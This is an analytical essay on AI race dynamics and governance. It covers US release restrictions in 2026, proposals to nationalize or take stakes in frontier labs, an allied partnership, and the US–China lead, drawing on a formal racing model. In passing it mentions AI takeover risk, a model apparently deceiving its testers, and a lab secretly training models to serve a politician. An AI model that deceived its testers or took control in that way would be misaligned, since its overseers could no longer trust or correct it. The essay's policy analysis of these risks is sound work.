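There is little sign that the controls slowed AI development. Nobody told either lab to stop training models or to keep its own researchers from using them. The one exception was Lutnick's letter, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable and Mythos. They had to wait two weeks for permission to use Mythos again. That may have held up some research, though Lutnick seems to have been concerned about foreign access, not the pace of the work. Anthropic launched a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, while Fable was still unavailable, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Once And Future Fable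 #5* noted. On the day GPT-5.6 came out, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described the leading companies as moving at "breakneck speed".

Rivals had no reason to slow down either. Officials restricted one model at a time instead of setting a common rule, and they left GPT-5.5 on sale even though Anthropic said it could do the same things. OpenAI could use the 19 days to win over Fable's customers, although it was holding back its own newest model for the last five of those days.

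The delays probably had little effect on which lab was ahead. In Gan's model, if two of three evenly matched labs lost 19 and 13 days and those delays lasted until the end of the takeoff, each lab's chance of winning the commercial prize would change by less than one percentage point. A longer restriction on a single lab would matter more, and no current rule prevents one. A lab that wants to protect its launch date therefore has good reason to work on staying friendly with officials, which does nothing to make its models safer.

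## Whether state ownership would end the race

In 2026 US officials kept particular models from the public for a few weeks, but the labs kept racing. Some people want the government to own the labs outright. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, October 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of untrustworthy oligarchs. Ackerman points to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade and keeps developing it. Ackerman complains that people outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

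Ackerman has no more faith in rules that the companies help to write. A draft bill backed by Anthropic would have regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't excuse smaller harms. But it is reasonable to ask why a company should help choose the threshold.

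*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn their research arms into national labs under Congress and run their data centers like water or power utilities. Congress would then fund training runs according to their cost and public benefit, and the companies would no longer train rival models to impress investors. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) describes a narrower proposal by two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, to nationalize parts of the industry, though Khanna would keep the state as a referee. Sam Altman has also mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

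State ownership is appealing as a remedy for racing because a single owner has no domestic rival to beat and no shareholders to satisfy. In Gan's model, racing labs stop slowing down at V = Nr + κ(N−1)π. With one owner, N is 1 and the formula becomes V = r, the same point as under a common rule. A government that also counted harm to the public would go slower still.

State ownership might also make an international deal easier. Five American companies and several Chinese ones would struggle to agree on a limit, because any of them could break it. Two governments would have only each other to watch, and each could respond to a violation by speeding up.

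### Owning the labs or binding them

A common rule on private companies would also remove the domestic contest, so the case for state ownership depends mainly on easier enforcement. Under a cap on research compute, auditors have to decide which jobs count as research and catch any lab that races in secret. A government that owned every lab could decide how many chips research gets. Its managers would have no profit to gain by hiding work, though a project director who wanted results before the next budget might still hide some. If a model seemed to be deceiving its testers, the government could stop using it immediately, without defending the decision in court.

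State ownership would end the race only if the government owned all the labs. Schneier and Sanders write about OpenAI and Anthropic, and taking over those two would leave Google, Meta and xAI in private hands. They would also put researchers on civil-service pay and let anyone who objected go elsewhere. Many would presumably join the remaining private labs, which could then race each other with better staff. To prevent this, the government would have to buy every frontier lab and forbid anyone to start another. A state monopoly would therefore also need a licensing law, under which the regulator rejects every private applicant.

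Buying Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost more than $3 trillion at their fall 2026 valuations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks the cost and the legal fights make nationalization very unlikely. Schneier and Sanders would avoid the price by waiting for the companies to fail, but three months after their essay, investors paid about $81 billion for shares in Anthropic. If the company failed later, its new owner would have to decide what to do about roughly $900 billion of spending commitments.

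A single owner could also go faster than any of the companies. If the government merged three equal labs, the new lab would have three times the compute of each. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a private lab would need about nine and a half months to reach that level. State ownership would remove one reason to hurry but make it possible to go faster, so the pace would depend largely on what the government wants from its lab.

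### A project built to win

Many of the people who have called for a state project want the United States to win a race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites a recommendation by a congressional commission on China for a "Manhattan Project" to build advanced AI. It argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that the leading labs will merge under government leadership because no startup can withstand all-out espionage by a state. The threat of espionage is a good reason to improve security, but a government that justified a project by the need to beat China would find it awkward to slow down.

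Davidson and Hadshar raise this problem in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which compares one centralized project with several regulated ones. Merging the labs might increase the American lead, giving the country more time to pause later. But if leaders had justified the merger to the public as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder. China might also merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

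Governments owned every nuclear weapon of the Cold War and still raced each other. Belfield blames secrecy for part of that race, including the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how hard two national projects would race, although the model leaves out foreign labs and the formula assumes that the rivals are level. With N at 2 and the other values unchanged, each government's hurdle for one more month of delay is

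0.5% + 7.5% × π

If both governments thought second place was worthless, π would be 1 and the hurdle would be 8%, close to the 8.3% for three racing companies. If each expected to keep most of what it had even if the other came first, π might be 0.25 and the hurdle about 2.4%. Two states that see AI as the key to military dominance could therefore race about as hard as the companies they replaced.

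### Power without rivals

Davidson and Hadshar are very uncertain, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. If there were several labs and one secretly trained its models to serve a politician, competitors with the skill to notice might expose it. A single project would have no such competitors, and it would work more closely with the White House than any of several labs could. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country.

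Their judgment depends partly on how likely they think an AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the danger from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who accepted the 75% in Gan's main example, and thought regulation of private labs would probably fail, might reasonably prefer the risk of a dictatorship to the risk of an AI takeover. They wouldn't have to choose between those risks if they thought a common rule could work.

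State ownership would also reduce outside scrutiny in less dramatic ways. Competing labs examine one another's models and publish safety research, partly to look more responsible than their rivals. Employees can quit and explain why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A researcher leaving a classified project would have to be far more careful about what he said. This is a problem for Ackerman, who complains that the public can't see inside the labs, because the public can't see inside a weapons program either.

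A single seller would also have less reason to offer good AI services cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, with legal limits on what the project may do. They haven't seen a design they find convincing, because officials could drop such arrangements once the project was powerful. Companies in a competitive market, by contrast, have to keep serving customers to survive.

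Secrecy would be hard on the staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts that the scientists at Los Alamos in the 1940s lived on site and could not communicate with the outside world. Modern secure facilities are less restrictive, but Belfield describes cramped, windowless rooms, bans on personal phones, and vetting that covers finances, drug use and relatives abroad. Some jobs are open only to citizens. He expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. People who want a slower race might welcome slower research, but the researchers who left would take their knowledge with them, possibly to other countries.

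The government could instead impose strict security on private labs, and each lab would have to bear the same cost. A single project would have fewer systems to defend but would be a more valuable target, so Davidson and Hadshar can't tell which arrangement would lose fewer secrets.

### How long the American lead would last

Neither state ownership nor a common rule for domestic developers would bind foreign ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that American labs lead China by four to eight months, but that China would need a year to catch up if they stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies train models on the answers of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that American labs discovered. They could also steal algorithms and finished models.

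If the lead is six months, the middle of the range, China would need 12 months to cover six months of American progress by itself, which is half the American pace. A complete American halt would therefore use up the lead in 12 months. If American labs instead slowed to half speed, and China had half as much new work to copy, the lead would shrink by a quarter of a month every month and last 24 months, but the labs would still give up 12 months of progress in that time. On these assumptions, the United States can spread out its delay but can't delay by more than about a year in total without losing the lead.

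This is only a rough calculation, because progress wouldn't stay steady during a takeoff and nobody knows how much China copies. But it fits the AI Futures Project's conclusion that domestic pacing gains "at most a year or so". A year is worth having, because in Gan's model a common rule with a 12-month limit on delay cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A year's delay is still far from the 69-month takeoff the same labs would choose without foreign rivals.

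Chinese models that anyone can download are already close behind American ones. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese competitors a few months behind the leading labs. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led a ranking of downloadable (open-weight) models by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Such comparisons may understate the American lead, since labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them. But the comparisons still matter commercially, because a customer who can't get a restricted American model can switch to a free Chinese one. The Cairo Review warns that each expansion of Washington's power over releases makes the Chinese models more attractive.

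Better security could give the United States more time. The AI Futures Project thinks American labs are far from able to keep out a determined foreign state. If the labs race to build a very powerful model and China steals it a week later, the country loses most of its lead when it matters most. Slowing down while the labs improve their security could leave it further ahead at that point. The government could get this benefit by owning or regulating the labs, as long as the labs did the security work during the delay.

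### Koonin's case against regulating development

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for instance in hiring, lending or medicine. But he thinks the development of more capable models will be hard to regulate, for three reasons.

Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone with the finished weights can copy them in seconds. Countries also tend to keep agreements only while they give up little by doing so, and limiting AI would mean giving up military power as well as money. AI offers better diagnoses, new drugs and higher crop yields, so Koonin doubts that voters would put up with restraint for long. He calls rules that slow only Western labs "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution",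 and adds that a lab under strict supervision could move abroad, split itself up or publish its models.

Koonin's point about detection is much weaker at the frontier than below it. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained on rented computers, which is small by leading labs' standards. Belfield reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at the largest training runs. These need enormous data centers, and many steps in the supply chain for their chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear exporters control. Governments can probably find out who is training frontier models, even if they can't stop others from matching those models a year or two later with cheaper methods. A lab trying to flee could move its staff and weights much more easily than its data centers.

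The argument about benefits doesn't apply equally to every limit. A rule that shifted compute from research to customers would give hospitals and farmers more AI in the short run. They would wait longer for the next generation of AI, and the delay could become unpopular, but it would be less painful than giving up the technology.

Koonin has a stronger point about national interest, since a government that expects AI to decide wars will be reluctant to hold back, whoever owns its labs. But the charge of abdication assumes that slowing American labs wouldn't affect China's pace. If the AI Futures Project is right about copying, China would slow down too, though by less. Koonin's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a domestic limit short and to watch Chinese progress while the limit is in place, but it doesn't rule one out.

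He would have labs keep records of their capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. He would also spend public money on defenses against AI attacks and on understanding how models work. He favors narrow international agreements on uses such as AI-designed biological weapons.

### What two governments could agree

The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could secure years of delay, perhaps decades. It would take longer to set up than a domestic rule, because each side would have to trust the other's auditors. It would also have to last. If both countries kept buying chips they weren't allowed to use for research, a breakdown would make all that compute available at once, and AI could then advance faster than if nobody had paused.

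Katzke (2025) treats the race between states to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident the other would too, and concludes that cooperation is achievable. There has been some movement toward cooperation. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested using the American lead to build a system of international oversight that might include China, and The Cairo Review reports that a dialogue on frontier models was under consideration when the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026.

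A government can bargain over an industry it doesn't own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. If US developers were already under a common rule, a president could offer to tighten it in return for a similar Chinese limit. Ownership would let the president carry out a deal more quickly, but it might make China less willing to trust one. Belfield points out that a national project could more easily hide the start of a training run, and The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will treat close ties between labs and the US government as evidence of a plan to contain China. Regulated private development can offer most of the advantage of having two parties negotiate.

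### A partnership with allies

Between private labs and a national monopoly, Belfield proposes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He ranks it against the two alternatives:

| | Private labs | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Worst | Middle | Best |
| Security against theft | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Safety | Worst | Middle | Best |
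| Avoiding a harmful race | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Avoiding conflict | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Preventing misuse by the developer | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Feasibility | Best | Middle | Worst |

One researcher expects a national project to provoke more racing than private labs do. Other states might fear that the United States would use the project against them, and start their own in response.

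The partnership would start with a pilot consisting of one large data center, probably in the United States, and one frontier model. If that went well, it would build a bigger one every year or two. Eventually chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, or even exclusively. After training a model on those chips, the partnership would sell or transfer them to licensed companies and move on to the next generation. Nobody would ban private training. The companies would train smaller models or build products on the partnership's model, so they would compete over products rather than over who reached the next level of capability first.

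This could end most of the domestic race without the government having to buy any company. It would rely heavily on chips, though, and a lab that found a much more efficient training method might keep up using older ones. Allies could check Washington somewhat by objecting or leaving, but Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. His model is the F-35 fighter program, which he admits is notorious for delays and overspending. The schedule may be the bigger problem, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts have AI fully automating coding between 2027 and 2030, and a partnership that added one data center every year or two might still be a pilot by then.

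### Public labs beside private ones

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, find that governments already build AI resources in four ways: they buy services from companies, fund networks of universities, invest in companies they influence, or run public options, the paper's term for government systems that operate alongside private ones.

Government purchases of AI services do not slow the race and may intensify it, since large contracts go mostly to the strongest companies and make leading the market more valuable. University networks are unlikely to affect the race much. New York's Empire AI, for example, gives researchers computing power for work that companies might not fund.

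A public option could make the race worse if it competed at the frontier. In Gan's model, a fourth lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. A public lab that stayed a year behind wouldn't intensify the race in the same way, but its cheap models would take customers mainly from the weakest private labs. Losing the race would then hurt those labs more, giving them another reason to hurry.

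Public labs might help more by training people. Sitaraman and Parek think governments that build their own systems understand the technology better and depend less on a few companies. A regulator could hire examiners from public labs who had trained large models themselves and owned no shares in the companies they examined.

### Public shares in private labs

The Financial Times reported that Altman has floated the idea that each leading AI company should give 5% of its shares to a US public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At the valuations of late 2026, the shares given by OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $158 billion. Schneier's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* describes and opposes Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50% stake, with voting shares and equal representation on the companies' boards. When President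 Trump showed interest in public stakes in June, no legal mechanism for them existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

A 5% state stake in each developer, without voting rights, wouldn't slow the race because, like an ordinary profits tax, it would take the same fraction of profits from the winner as from the losers.

If the government owned half of every frontier lab, with voting shares, the effect could be much bigger. It would gain nothing when one lab beat another, because it would own the same share of both. Its directors could also have all the labs slow down together, which would amount to imposing a common rule. This depends on the government holding equal stakes in every frontier lab. If it owned half of OpenAI and none of Google, it would benefit from OpenAI beating Google.

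The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that a share of the profits inevitably becomes a share in running the company. For someone who wants to slow the race, that control is the appeal of the Sanders plan. But the government would also profit from the growth of companies it regulates, a conflict of interest that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises even for a 5% stake. If the fund paid dividends to the public, millions of voters would also have a reason to want the labs to grow quickly.
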